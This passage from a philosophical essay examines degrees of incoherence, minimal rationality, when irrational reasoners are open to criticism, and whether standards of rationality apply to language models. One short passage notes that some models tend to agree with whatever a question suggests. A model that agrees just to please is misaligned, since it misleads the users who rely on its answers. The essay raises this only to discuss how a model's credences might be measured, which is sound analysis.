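Fay and Gus leave out a step that coherent people need when they update their credences. Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, and sees it land heads. She multiplies 0.5 by the chance of heads on each hypothesis, and gets 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the two-headed one. These add up to only 0.75, so she divides both by 0.75 to get credences of one third and two thirds. If she skipped the division, she would become incoherent despite starting out coherent. So it is not surprising that when people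 skip it, chance determines whether they become more coherent or less.

Babic leaves the division out because dividing by the total after the toss would immediately make Gus coherent, however incoherent he had been before. Degrees of incoherence of this kind would disappear as soon as people learned anything. All that would matter is whether someone's credences can be rescaled to add up to 1, as Gus's can and Fay's at first cannot. Babic adds that we cannot simply forbid credences like Fay's, since statisticians regularly start from curves with infinite areas and get sensible results.

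The theory has a gap here, because anyone who thinks that incoherence comes in degrees needs to explain how incoherent people should learn from evidence. For example, she might require them to plan their responses to evidence so that a bettor could never be certain of winning more from them than before. But the gap does not affect the comparison between Ann and Bob, which concerns their current credences.

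Comparative consistency also seems too strong. Suppose that Ann is coherent about the train but has credences of 0.6 and 0.5 about whether it will rain, whereas Bob is coherent about the rain but has credences of 0.9 and 0.8 about the train. Bob is more incoherent than Ann. Then the train pulls in, and both become certain of when it arrived. Bob's credences are now all coherent and Ann's are not, but only because the evidence happened to settle the question he was confused about. We can therefore say that his credences are more coherent than hers without concluding that he is the better reasoner.

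### From credences to rules of inference

These measures apply to someone's credences at one time, but Grüne-Yanoff was comparing ways of reasoning. We cannot compare those just by how incoherent their results are. On the platform, the traveller may have been certain of both premises and of her conclusion, and those three credences are coherent. Someone who follows no rule may also avoid incoherence, because her beliefs are unrelated to each other.

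Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue that philosophers wrongly assume that attitudes are coherent whenever they are not incoherent. This assumption overlooks the difference between attitudes that cohere and random, unrelated ones. Risberg and Fogal propose an account of coherence based on support. If coherence requires support, the person who follows no rule is not coherent just because their attitudes don't conflict. The traveller does a little better, because an empty platform is some evidence that the railway has cancelled the train.

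Following a flawed rule can be more accurate than following no rule. Suppose the railway cancels the train on 10 of 100 afternoons, and the platform is empty on those 10 afternoons and on 18 others. If the traveller concludes, whenever she sees an empty platform, that the train is cancelled, she is right 10 times out of 28, or about 36 per cent of the time. Someone who follows no rule might draw the same conclusion whenever it occurred to her, whether or not the platform was empty. She would be right only about 10 per cent of the time.

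The numbers in the example do not matter. If the platform is always empty when the train is cancelled, then:

P(cancelled | empty) = P(cancelled) / P(empty)

Since P(empty) cannot be greater than 1, the left-hand side is never smaller than P(cancelled). People who affirm the consequent of a true conditional will therefore be right at least as often as people who draw the same conclusion at random. They still reason badly, because they are far too confident. The traveller should have treated the empty platform as evidence of a cancellation and checked the departure board.

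Grüne-Yanoff is right that being systematic does not by itself make someone more rational. Suppose that whenever the platform is *crowded*, someone concludes that the train is cancelled. Her rule is just as general as the traveller's and just as easy to understand, but her conclusion is always false. She would do better to follow no rule. One bad rule is better than another because it is better at helping people find out the truth.

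He might reply that this compares how successful people are, not how rational they are. But he allows that norms of rationality may rest on the benefits of reasoning in a certain way, and true beliefs are surely among those benefits. Sometimes how often a rule leads to the truth will depend on the circumstances, and then there may be no general answer to which of two bad rules is worse.

In the card task, however, we can compare some rules without knowing anything about the circumstances. The subjects who used modus ponens but neglected modus tollens missed a conclusion they could have drawn, but they never went from true premises to a false conclusion. If they had also affirmed the consequent, they would have drawn the same conclusions and some unjustified ones. Other things being equal, it is better to reason with an incomplete set of good rules than to add a bad one.

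This undermines Grüne-Yanoff's reply to the defender of the rationality requirement. An explanation on which the subjects neglect a good rule presents them as more rational than some other explanations do, and perhaps as rational as their choices allow. But this helps the defender only a little. If an explanation meets the requirement whenever no rival that fits the evidence presents people as more rational, then it can do so even when it presents them as reasoning very badly. The requirement helps us choose between explanations, but it doesn't show that people must reach some minimum of rationality before we can explain what they do.

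### A standard for finite reasoners

Ann can discover that she is incoherent by adding two numbers. But people have thousands of beliefs, and a conflict can involve many of them at once. In *Minimal Rationality* (1981), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued that we should not hold people to the standard of an ideal logician.

Writing out a truth table is one way to check whether beliefs are consistent. Each row gives one possible combination of truth and falsity for the basic statements that the beliefs are about. The beliefs are consistent if they are all true in at least one row. Each basic statement doubles the number of rows, so a table for *n* statements has 2<sup>*n*</sup> rows. Ten statements need 1,024 rows, and twenty need more than a million.

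Cherniak illustrates the problem with an imaginary computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed, it would check about 10<sup>41</sup> rows. A table for just 138 independent statements has about 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup> rows, so the computer would not finish. A person's beliefs about her own street probably involve more than 138 statements.

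Truth tables are a slow way to check consistency, and there are better ones. But checking consistency belongs to a class of problems called NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. Some of these problems, which make up a class called P, are also easy to solve. Nobody has proved that P does not include all of NP, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes this conjecture as perhaps the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. If the conjecture is true, no method can check consistency quickly in every case, because checking consistency is among the hardest problems in NP.

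This leaves open how difficult people's actual beliefs are to check. Many sets of beliefs are easy to check, since most of what someone believes about trains has nothing to do with what she believes about cheese. Computers can often check large sets of statements by using this kind of separation. But nobody can know in advance that all her beliefs will be easy to check, and people have limited time to decide what to do.

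The measures of incoherence have the same problem. To calculate how far all her credences were from the nearest coherent ones, a person would first need to know which combinations of truth and falsity were possible, and she was supposed to learn that from the truth table. We can use the measures to evaluate small groups of credences, as we did with Ann and Bob, but nobody could use them to monitor all their own thinking.

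Cherniak's alternative is a standard of minimal rationality. A minimally rational person may have inconsistent beliefs, but avoids blatant inconsistencies. She need not see everything that follows from her beliefs, but she generally sees what follows directly, and she reliably makes simple inferences when she needs them. The harder an inference is, the less the standard requires her to make it. Cherniak argues that the standard must be high enough that we can still predict what people will do from what they believe and want, and low enough that creatures with limited time and memory can meet it.

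This standard is vague, because there is no exact point at which an inference becomes difficult or an inconsistency becomes blatant. It also depends on what someone needs to know. A conflict between two beliefs about medieval trade may never matter to her, but one about when her train leaves matters today. A person may also reasonably choose not to look for conflicts in some areas. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others recommend simple rules of thumb that often give accurate answers quickly, even though people who use them will sometimes contradict themselves.

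Minimal rationality still rules out a lot. An author can meet the standard even if her theory contains a contradiction that takes forty pages to prove. The traveller with two departure times does not meet it, because she could have discovered the conflict in one step and needed to do so before she accepted the invitation to tea. Bob does not meet it either if someone has just asked him how likely the train is to be late and how likely it is not to be, because he can easily see that his answers, 0.9 and 0.8, add up to more than 1.

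## When irrationality is open to criticism

The traveller with two departure times falls short even of Cherniak's modest standard. That alone doesn't leave her open to criticism, since a station clock can also fall short of a standard, and we don't criticise clocks. Her sister waited in vain for a call from the train. What else has to be true of the traveller before her sister can fairly say to her, "You should have noticed"?

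### Evaluation, criticism and blame

Someone who says that the station clock runs ten minutes slow is evaluating it. She reports that it falls short of a standard, and she assumes only that the standard is sensible for clocks. We can evaluate people in the same way, as an optician does when he tells a patient that she is short-sighted.

When we tell a traveller "You should not have concluded that the train wasn't running", we are criticising her, and we expect her to defend her conclusion or give it up. We assume that she could have seen what was wrong with her inference, and that the standard she broke has some authority over her. Not every standard does. Brown (2024), in *Is Rationality Normative for Reasoning?*, gives the example of chess, whose rules have no authority over someone who has no reason to play. Way, in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, similarly contrasts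 morality and prudence, which are normative in this sense, with etiquette and freemasonry, which are not. A person is criticisable, and not merely defective, if she is open to a complaint addressed to her as a reasoner.

Blaming someone involves more than criticising their reasoning. If the sister is hurt because the traveller didn't care enough to check the time, she assumes that the traveller owed her some care and failed to show it. If nobody had been expecting a call, we could have criticised the same bad reasoning, but the sister would have had nothing to resent. People can also deserve blame when their reasoning is excellent, as when a thief plans a burglary without a single error.

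### Kiesewetter's argument

In *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), the philosopher Benjamin Kiesewetter argues from our practice of criticism to the conclusion that rationality is normative. He says that calling people irrational is "different in character from moral blame, but it is still criticism". His argument has two premises:

1. Anyone who is irrational is criticisable for it.
2. People are criticisable only if they had decisive reason to respond differently.
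3. So anyone who is irrational had decisive reason to respond differently.

A decisive reason is strong enough to settle what someone ought to do or believe. Kiesewetter counts only reasons that a person's evidence makes available to her, so he need not say that Lois was irrational to eat the contaminated fish.

The first premise fits the way people talk. The philosopher Nadeem Hussain points out that people feel challenged when they are told they are irrational, and that the speaker cannot cancel the challenge. We can say that a clock is slow and add that nobody needs to correct it. But if we told the traveller that her plans were irrational and added that we weren't suggesting she change anything, she would wonder what we meant.

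But people are not criticisable for every incoherence. Suppose the railway announces that the traveller's train will leave an hour earlier. She needs a moment to work out that she can no longer stay for cake, and it would be absurd to criticise her for having conflicting plans during that moment. Kiesewetter can say that she was not irrational, because rationality does not require limited creatures to adjust instantly. This protects the premise, but it means we must sometimes decide whether a criticism would be fair before we can decide whether someone is irrational.

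Kiesewetter defends the second premise in the chapter *Rationality, Reasons, and Criticism*. He considers three other accounts of what makes people criticisable: that they violated a subjective "ought", that they malfunctioned, or that they acted less than virtuously.

A subjective "ought" concerns what someone should do given her own beliefs, however mistaken they are. This notion works well for the traveller who stays on the sofa although she thinks she should leave, but badly for Ava, the activist who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. If Ava cannot bring herself to intend this, she violates a subjective "ought", but nobody should complain to her about that failure, and any complaint we do make will be about her belief.

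Malfunction is not enough to justify criticism either. A woman whose hands shake will understand us if we mention it, but we don't tell her that she ought to have kept them still.

The account based on virtue is harder to dismiss. Bea glanced at a notice saying her train would be late, but ignored it and believed the train would be late because she wanted it to be. Her evidence supported this belief, so she had no decisive reason against holding it. Yet we can criticise her for basing it on a wish. Kiesewetter could reply that she had decisive reason not to form the belief *in that way*. This seems reasonable, but it makes the premise less informative. If there is a decisive reason against every bad way of reasoning, then "she had decisive reason to respond differently" may mean little more than "she reasoned badly".

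Even if both premises are true, they do not show that anyone has reason to be coherent for its own sake. Kiesewetter accepts this. On his view, incoherent attitudes are irrational because at least one of them is bound to go against the person's reasons. For example, no one could have sufficient evidence both that the train leaves at five and that it does not. If someone believes both, we know that she has failed to respond to a reason, even if we don't yet know which.

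A review of *The Normativity of Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a powerful challenge to this account. Sometimes our reasons permit several attitudes without requiring any of them, and we can combine permitted attitudes irrationally. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone may either go to the supermarket or stay at home. She intends to go and correctly believes she has to get on her bike to do so, but she doesn't intend to get on her bike. Each of these is permissible by itself, so it is hard to say which decisive reason she has ignored.

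Kiesewetter replies that people who keep intentions they will not carry out are liable to waste resources. This is a good reply if the shopper has already spent half an hour writing a list, but it does not help with beliefs. Suppose the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 that it will rain, and so of either 0.4 or 0.39 that it won't. Someone with credences of 0.61 and 0.4 is incoherent, but she wastes nothing. Kiesewetter would have to deny that evidence ever leaves people this much choice in order to keep his account.

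### Kolodny's challenge

In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), Niko Kolodny argues that we may have no reason to be coherent as such. Brown explains three of Kolodny's objections to the view that rationality is normative.

Suppose a man has convinced himself that he has decisive reason to eat your car. If rationality requires him to intend to do what he thinks he has decisive reason to do, and if we always have reason to do what rationality requires, then he has given himself a reason to eat your car merely by forming a silly belief. The usual reply is to read the requirement as wide-scope, so that he can comply by dropping the belief. But if he is psychologically unable to drop it, he can comply only by intending to eat the car. If a reason to do something is also a reason to take the necessary means to it, he still has a reason to intend to eat the car. Some philosophers respond by rejecting this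 principle about means.

Kolodny also doubts that anyone can give a general answer to the question in his title. Coherent beliefs often help us find the truth, and coherent plans often help us get what we want, but there are exceptions. If someone's aim would harm her, she may be better off failing to take the means to it. Other philosophers have suggested that we have to be coherent to govern ourselves, to be agents, or to be interpretable by other people. The last suggestion resembles Davidson's view, but he required only that most of a person's attitudes fit together. The traveller's single contradiction doesn't make her hard to interpret.

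His remaining objection is that coherence plays no part in ordinary deliberation. To find out when her train leaves, the traveller looks at the departure board. She doesn't count a belief's fit with her other beliefs about the evidence as a further reason to hold it.

Kolodny still has to explain why it seems that irrational people *ought* to change their minds. He answers that this "ought" comes from the person's own view of her reasons. The traveller on the sofa thinks she has decisive reason to leave by four. A friend who says "then you ought to get going" is drawing her attention to how things look to her. If the railway has cancelled the train, she may have no reason to leave, and the conflict between her judgement and her intentions does not give her one.

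Bridges argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that this explanation fails. It does seem to work better for akrasia than for some other kinds of incoherence. The traveller who never compared her two departure times had no opinion about which belief she should give up, so we cannot be reminding her of that opinion when we say she should have noticed the conflict.

Hussain and Worsnip try to avoid Kolodny's objections by saying rationality gives us reasons about how to deliberate, not reasons for particular attitudes. For Worsnip, the fact that a combination of attitudes is incoherent is a reason to treat it as off-limits when we decide what to think. The man who wants to eat your car would then have no reason to intend to eat it. Brown objects that this undermines the original motive for thinking rationality is normative. When we call people irrational, we seem to be telling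 them to change their attitudes, but on this view rationality gives them no reason to do so.

### Broome's uncertainty

Broome separates the question of what rationality requires from the question of whether we have any reason to comply. Catholicism requires people not to eat meat on Fridays, but we can still ask whether anyone has a reason not to. He distinguishes three claims about whatever rationality requires:

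- (strong) you ought to do it, because rationality requires it;
- (medium) the fact that rationality requires it is a reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh this one;
- (weak) there is some reason to do it, but the reason may not be that rationality requires it.

Suppose that someone could prevent a war by having contradictory beliefs. The strong claim implies that she ought not to have them, while the medium claim implies only that she has a reason not to. Preventing a war is surely a stronger reason to have them.

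Broome found no satisfactory argument even for the weak claim. One theory he considers holds that our beliefs are themselves reasons for further beliefs. If you believe that it is raining, and that the snow will melt if it rains, these two beliefs would give you sufficient reason to believe that the snow will melt. Broome objects that the theory assumes what it is supposed to prove.

Broome did not conclude that the claims are false. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, he called the matter an open question, and in 2007 he was inclined to accept the medium claim. According to Shackel, Broome affirms that claim in his 2013 book but rejects the arguments for it that he considers. Broome compares rationality with morality. He thinks that moral requirements surely give us reasons, although philosophers find it notoriously hard to explain why. The comparison is fair, but we are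 much more confident that we have reason not to be cruel than that we have reason to avoid every small incoherence. If no argument supports either claim, we can more easily give up the one about coherence.

### A coherent fanatic and a muddled believer

Suppose Ava overcomes her hesitation, forms the intention, and sets about finding the means. Her attitudes now fit together.

Nora, by contrast, has read on the departure board that her train leaves at five, and she believes it. But she has also confused herself into thinking that a friend's vague memory of a six o'clock departure is better evidence than the board. She believes that her evidence favours six, but still believes that the train leaves at five. These two beliefs conflict, although her belief about the train is true and well supported.

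On Broome's view, Ava may be perfectly rational. In *Rationality versus normativity*, Broome (2021) argues that rationality depends only on how things are in a person's mind, and that someone can fail to do what she ought without being irrational. He takes Hume's remark about preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger to mean that our faculty of reason does not rule out the preference. On this reading, Hume could still have agreed that we have every reason not to have it. We can therefore say that Ava's plan is monstrous and that she ought to abandon it, without calling her irrational. Nora is irrational, but Broome cannot prove that this gives her a reason to change.

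Kiesewetter can criticise both women for ignoring their reasons. Nothing available to Ava supports her belief about what she ought to do, so she is irrational, however well her attitudes fit together. Nora has decisive reason to stop trusting her friend's memory more than the board, but she has no reason to change her mind about the train.

Kolodny would say that Ava's coherence is no reason in favour of her plan. If we told Nora, "Then you ought to believe that it leaves at six," we would be describing how things look to her and giving her bad advice.

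Nora should change her opinion of the evidence. The three philosophers can agree about that, but they disagree about what is wrong with the conflict between her beliefs. Imagine her brother, who makes the same misjudgement about the evidence and therefore believes that the train leaves at six. He is more coherent than Nora, so Broome can say that he is more rational in this respect. For Kiesewetter he does worse, because he has two badly supported beliefs and she has only one. Which of them we should prefer depends on whether we are assessing their coherence or their response to the evidence.

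### What makes a reasoner answerable?

These philosophers disagree about which reasons an irrational person has. We also need to know what makes her someone we can ask to respond to those reasons.

Paul Boghossian suggests part of an answer in "What Is Inference?" (2014). He holds that in an inference, the thinker takes her premises to support her conclusion, and draws the conclusion because of this. Philosophers call this the taking condition, and it distinguishes inferences from thoughts that merely follow one another. In one of his examples, a depressed man thinks, "I am having so much fun," and then thinks of all the suffering in the world. He doesn't take his fun to show that there is suffering, so he hasn't inferred one from the other. The traveller who saw an empty platform took it to show that the railway had cancelled her train. We can therefore ask her why she thought so, and point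 out what is wrong with her answer.

It is hard to say what taking premises to support a conclusion involves. If it is a further belief, that these premises support this conclusion, then a reasoner seems to need another inference to get from the premises and that belief to the conclusion. That inference would require yet another belief, and so on without end. Requiring such a belief also seems too demanding for young children, who draw conclusions before they have any idea of support. We could avoid both problems by saying that a reasoner takes the premises to support the conclusion if she is disposed to treat them as grounds for it, for example by giving up the conclusion when she discovers that a premise is false. But a small child can have this disposition too, so it may be too ordinary to make someone answerable.

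People can also be answerable for their irrationality without making an inference. The traveller with two departure times drew no conclusion from them, and her sister complains that she didn't.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives a broader test. Scanlon calls an attitude judgment-sensitive if an ideally rational person would have it when she judged there was sufficient reason for it and lose it when she judged there was not. Beliefs and intentions are judgment-sensitive, but hunger is not. We can ask the traveller what reasons she has for believing that the train leaves at six, but if we ask why she is hungry, she can only tell us what caused it.

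Pamela Hieronymi explains why we can ask people for their reasons even when they did not choose their attitudes. On her account, someone who believes that the train leaves at six has settled the question of whether it does, and so is answerable to considerations that bear on that question. Although they could not have decided to believe it for a reward, we can still ask for their reasons, even if they say the belief just came to them.

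Scanlon and Hieronymi thus identify the kinds of attitude for which we can ask people's reasons. Their views leave open whether a particular person with such an attitude can respond to reasons for or against it.

### Excuse and exemption

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson describes two ways we come to withdraw our usual demands on people. Sometimes we learn something about what a person did, for example that she didn't know or couldn't help it. We still think she owes us consideration, but we no longer think she failed to show it. In other cases, we learn that the person is a young child or seriously ill, so we suspend the demands themselves and think about how to teach, manage or treat her. Philosophers now call the first an excuse and the second an exemption.

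We can extend Strawson's distinction between excuses and exemptions, which he drew in writing about resentment and gratitude, to criticism of reasoning. A reasoner who has an excuse is still answerable, but the excuse explains why a complaint would be unfair on this occasion. A reasoner who is exempt is not answerable, at least about some subject or for some time.

A four-year-old tells her father that a tall glass holds more juice than the short one did, a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman describe. She cannot yet see why she is wrong, so we can evaluate her reasoning without criticising her. Her father may still ask, "Are you sure?", because children learn to respond to reasons partly by answering such questions before they are fully able to. Her exemption from criticism is limited to certain subjects. If she says that her brother has eaten her biscuit when she can see it on her plate,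 her father can fairly tell her to look again.

Suppose a doctor misplaces a decimal point after twenty hours on duty and works out a dose ten times too large. She knows how to do the calculation, and when the pharmacist questions the figure, she sees her mistake at once. Her tiredness may excuse her from blame, but the pharmacist was right to ask for her reasons and to expect her to correct the dose. How good the excuse is depends on what she could have done earlier. If the hospital gave her no chance to rest, we should complain to the hospital. If she ignored an offer of relief and a rule that a colleague must check such doses, we can criticise those decisions, because she was able to make better ones at the time.

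The third case is a man with the Capgras delusion, who believes that an impostor has replaced his wife. She reminds him of things that only the two of them could know, and he says the impostor has studied her well. We normally ask people for reasons for their beliefs, and he can even offer some for his. But if nothing we told him could change his mind, we would be wrong to complain that he ought to have listened, even though his belief is badly supported and conflicts with much else he believes.

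When a man's delusion is exempt from criticism, the rest of his thinking need not be. If he adds up a bill wrongly, his wife can point out the mistake and expect him to correct it. The exemption may also be temporary, since he may become able to reconsider the delusion as he recovers. People who suspend every demand on him because of one delusion treat him as less capable than he is.

Like a man with a delusion, a stubborn man may refuse to change his mind, but he is still open to criticism. To tell them apart, we can look at what happens when circumstances change. The stubborn man may immediately recognise the same bad argument when his neighbour uses it, or give up his opinion when he has to bet on it. This suggests that he can respond to the relevant reasons but doesn't bother to. If the man with the delusion would keep his belief whatever the consequences and whoever presented the evidence,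 we have better grounds for thinking that he can't respond to them.

His case also raises a problem for Kiesewetter's first premise. If the man is irrational but not criticisable, then not everyone who is irrational is criticisable for it. Kiesewetter could say that the standards of rationality do not apply to the delusion, so that the man is arational about his wife but rational about his bills. But a delusion seems to be one of the clearest cases of irrational belief, and the man defends it with the same abilities he uses in the rest of his life. A better premise would cover only people who are able to respond to the reasons in question. The tired doctor and the traveller with two departure times would still be open to criticism, but Kiesewetter could no longer conclude from our practice of criticism that irrational people *always* had decisive reason to respond differently.

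## Do standards of rationality apply to language models?

The man with the delusion can be criticised about his bills but not about his wife, and a station clock can't be criticised for irrationality at all. It is harder to tell whether standards of rationality apply to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model may give a train's departure time as five o'clock in one answer and six o'clock in the next, then output an apology when a user points out the contradiction. The model has broken a standard of rationality if such standards apply to it, but otherwise it is arational and the apology is just more text.

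A language model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable numerical weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers make one in two stages. They first pre-train it on trillions of words from books, websites and other sources. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The pre-trained network can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on sample conversations and adjust the weights again so that it produces more of the answers human raters prefer.

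### Text and truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a model might carry information without believing anything. We can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but the snow knows nothing about animals. It is natural to say that a chatbot knows that Paris is in France, and knowing something involves believing it, but they think this way of speaking is not enough to show that the chatbot has beliefs.

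Hofweber and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. To decide, they consider what would make a state defective. Truth is the standard for beliefs, but not for every state that represents something. If a cook falsely believes that he is the head chef, his belief is defective even if it gives him confidence, but nothing is wrong with his only imagining it.

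By this test, a model that has had only pre-training has no beliefs, because its internal states are supposed to help it predict text. If many writers wrongly take Istanbul to be the capital of Turkey, a state that represents Istanbul as the capital would help to predict what they write, so it would serve its purpose even though it was false. Such a model is arational. We also have no reason to demand consistency from it, since the text it is supposed to capture is full of contradictions, while the world that people learn from contains none.

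According to Hofweber and colleagues, fine-tuning can change this. If raters reward truthful answers, the internal states that produce those answers can acquire the function of being true, and can then be beliefs. Developers might achieve the same by connecting the model to a camera, or by pre-training it on text chosen because it is true, not text that just happens to be true. Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so a standard of truth also requires consistency.

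### From what a state is for to what it ought to be

According to this argument, how developers trained a model shows what its states are for, which in turn shows how those states ought to fit together. Both steps are open to doubt.

Stored information is not a belief just because it has the function of being true. Suppose two clocks in the same station show times ten minutes apart. Both are meant to show the right time, and at least one fails, but neither the clocks nor the station is irrational. Similarly, a railway's database may give the same train two departure times, five and six. Its staff designed it to be accurate, and its entries represent trains, but we would not accuse it of having incoherent beliefs. Lexicographers also try to make their dictionaries true, yet Hofweber and colleagues deny that a dictionary knows anything.

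The database's entries seem to be unconnected. If a clerk corrects one, the other stays the same. But a traveller who learns that her train leaves at five will normally stop believing that it leaves at six. To decide whether a model is more like the traveller than the database, we need to know how its states affect one another, which we cannot learn from its training history.

The step from training to function is also uncertain. Raters can reward only what they *think* is true. If they believe that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey and reward the answer "Istanbul", it is unclear whether the model has learned what they were training it to do or has failed. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that people face a similar one, since our senses may connect us only with how things appear.

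The reply is fair, but the comparison with people also makes it harder to distinguish fine-tuned from pre-trained models. Natural selection favoured true beliefs only because they helped our ancestors survive and have children, and Stich's rats survived by avoiding harmless food. True representations are useful to a pre-trained model in a similar way, because they help it predict text. If that kind of usefulness makes truth the standard for our beliefs, it is hard to see why it would not do the same for the model's states. If it doesn't make truth the standard for our beliefs, something other than our evolutionary history must set that standard, and a model might have or lack it however its developers trained the model.

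Fine-tuning for truthfulness gives developers and users a clear standard by which a contradictory answer is a fault. But we judge clocks by a clear standard too, and a clock that shows the wrong time is not irrational. Hofweber and colleagues need more than such a standard to show that a model with contradictory states is irrational.

### A credence from "yes" and "no"

If a fine-tuned model has beliefs, we can ask how strong they are. A model's probabilities concern which token comes next, and a credence concerns whether a proposition is true. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model a question and looking at how probable it makes each possible reply. Suppose that the probabilities are:

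| Reply | "Is it the case that Ankara is the capital of Turkey?" | "Is it the case that Ankara is not the capital of Turkey?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "indeed" | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| "No" | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Other ways of disagreeing, such as "never" | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Anything else | 0.28 | 0.20 |

We cannot simply take the 0.50 for "yes" as the model's credence that Ankara is the capital. This would ignore the other ways of agreeing, and it would count every evasive reply as a sign of doubt. Hofweber and colleagues therefore divide the total probability of agreeing, *as*(*p*), by the total probability of either agreeing or disagreeing, where *ds*(*p*) is the probability of disagreeing:

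cr(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*))

The model's credence that Ankara is the capital is 0.54/0.72, or 0.75. Counting only "yes" and "no" gives an approximation of 0.50/0.66, or about 0.76.

Its credence that Ankara is *not* the capital is 0.32/0.80, or 0.40. The two credences add up to 1.15, so they are incoherent. The definition allows this because it treats the negation as a separate statement, without assuming that a model disagrees with a statement exactly as strongly as it agrees with its negation. If the model's states aim at truth, the accuracy arguments for coherent credences apply to it as they do to Ann and Bob.

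Hofweber and colleagues leave replies such as "I am quite sure" out of the calculation so they can ask whether the confidence a model expresses matches its credence. They also say their definition captures only the beliefs a model's answers reveal, so it would not work for a model that could lie.

A more common problem may be that some models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. If fine-tuning made "yes" a more probable reply to every question, the model's credences in a statement about Turkey and in its negation would both rise, although nothing in the model about Turkey had changed. Similarly, a person who nods at everything she hears doesn't necessarily believe all of it. To distinguish a tendency to agree from a real conflict among credences, we would have to compare answers to many questions, including some that ask the model to name Turkey's capital.

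Millière and Buckner report wider doubts from Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, who argue that nobody has found a reliable way to measure a model's confidence. One method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the count depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. If "yes" has a probability of 0.75 and "no" has 0.25, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, even though the weights and the question stay the same. The definition above avoids this problem by using the network's own probabilities. But Keeling and Street object that there is still no secure way to infer a credence in a proposition from the probability of a token.

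### Conflicting norms

Hofweber and colleagues warn against immediately concluding that a model with incoherent credences is irrational. A fine-tuned model is still a product of pre-training on incoherent text. It should be consistent as a believer, but it should also reproduce the text's contradictions as a model of that text. An inconsistent answer might violate the first norm by complying with the second.

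They suggest testing this by pre-training new models on text whose coherence the experimenters control. If the text contained no contradictions, any contradictions in the model would be failures of rationality. If the text were slightly incoherent, we could ask how much more incoherent the model was. Nobody can run this test on ordinary models, because their training text is too large and too contradictory to check.

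Such an experiment could show where a model's contradictions come from. But once developers have fine-tuned the model to be truthful, it is doubtful that the norm of reproducing its training text still applies to it. A clerk who learned at an American firm to write the month before the day might write 10/7 for the seventh of October after moving to a British firm that wants the day first. His old training explains the mistake, but the American rule no longer applies to him. Similarly, contradictory training text may explain why a model is incoherent without making its incoherence correct by any standard that its developers or users now accept.

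### Must a thinker be mostly rational?

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT fails to respond correctly to its evidence so thoroughly that we should not regard it as a thinker at all. Their argument has two premises:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

They call a thinker "rational" if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if its premises entail or confirm its conclusion. The first premise of their argument is therefore about how thinkers generally reason, and it allows for the errors that psychologists find in people.

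Stoljar and Zhang defend their second premise by saying that any beliefs a model started from would be about words. For example, it might believe that "Ankara" often follows "the capital of Turkey is". If it then concluded that Ankara is the capital of Turkey, it would be confusing facts about words with facts about cities. It could avoid the confusion by drawing conclusions only about words, but then it would not be thinking about the world.

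This premise seems weak. What people write about Turkey is often good evidence about Turkey, just as marks on a printed timetable are good evidence about trains. Inferring facts about cities from words requires assuming that the writers are fairly reliable, but readers assume this all the time. It is also unclear why a model's starting beliefs would have to be about words. Developers pre-train a model to predict tokens, but Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from this that predicting tokens is all it does.

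Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue against the first premise instead. They say that anyone who is irrational makes bad inferences, that a bad inference is still an inference, and that inferring is a way of thinking. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's homework does not conclude that the pupil made no inference.

Gottlieb and colleagues show that, on several different theories of inference, a mistaken inference is still an inference. On Boghossian's view, someone who infers takes her premises to support her conclusion, and she can do this even when they don't, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees it. On another theory, inferring means following a formal rule built into the mind, and that rule could be a bad one, such as affirming the consequent. Cameron Buckner's theory doesn't require formal rules. In his example, lions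 learn that they can safely attack giraffes that are stuck in a sandy riverbed. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a lioness who attacks when the sand is slightly too shallow and gets kicked in the head. She still made an inference, although it was mistaken.

Gottlieb and colleagues are right about bad inferences, but this does not refute the premise. Stoljar and Zhang can agree that anyone who is irrational must be thinking, and add that anyone who thinks must be mostly rational. It follows only that nobody is *mostly* irrational, which Davidson already believed. To refute Stoljar and Zhang, Gottlieb and colleagues would need to describe a thinker who makes mostly bad inferences, and to answer Davidson's question of how we could tell what such a thinker believed.

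However, Stoljar and Zhang offer little support for their premise. They say it would be better to assume that someone who never responds correctly to evidence is not a thinker. Even if we accept this, it concerns an extreme case, and a chatbot that gets most questions about capitals right and a few wrong is not obviously one.

### The association argument

Gottlieb and colleagues do not think that language models make inferences. They hold that if models think at all, they probably only associate, moving from one thought to another because the two are linked. For example, someone who hears "Paris" may think of France without inferring anything. Association of this kind is arational, so a mind that only associated would think, but its thinking could not be assessed as rational or irrational.

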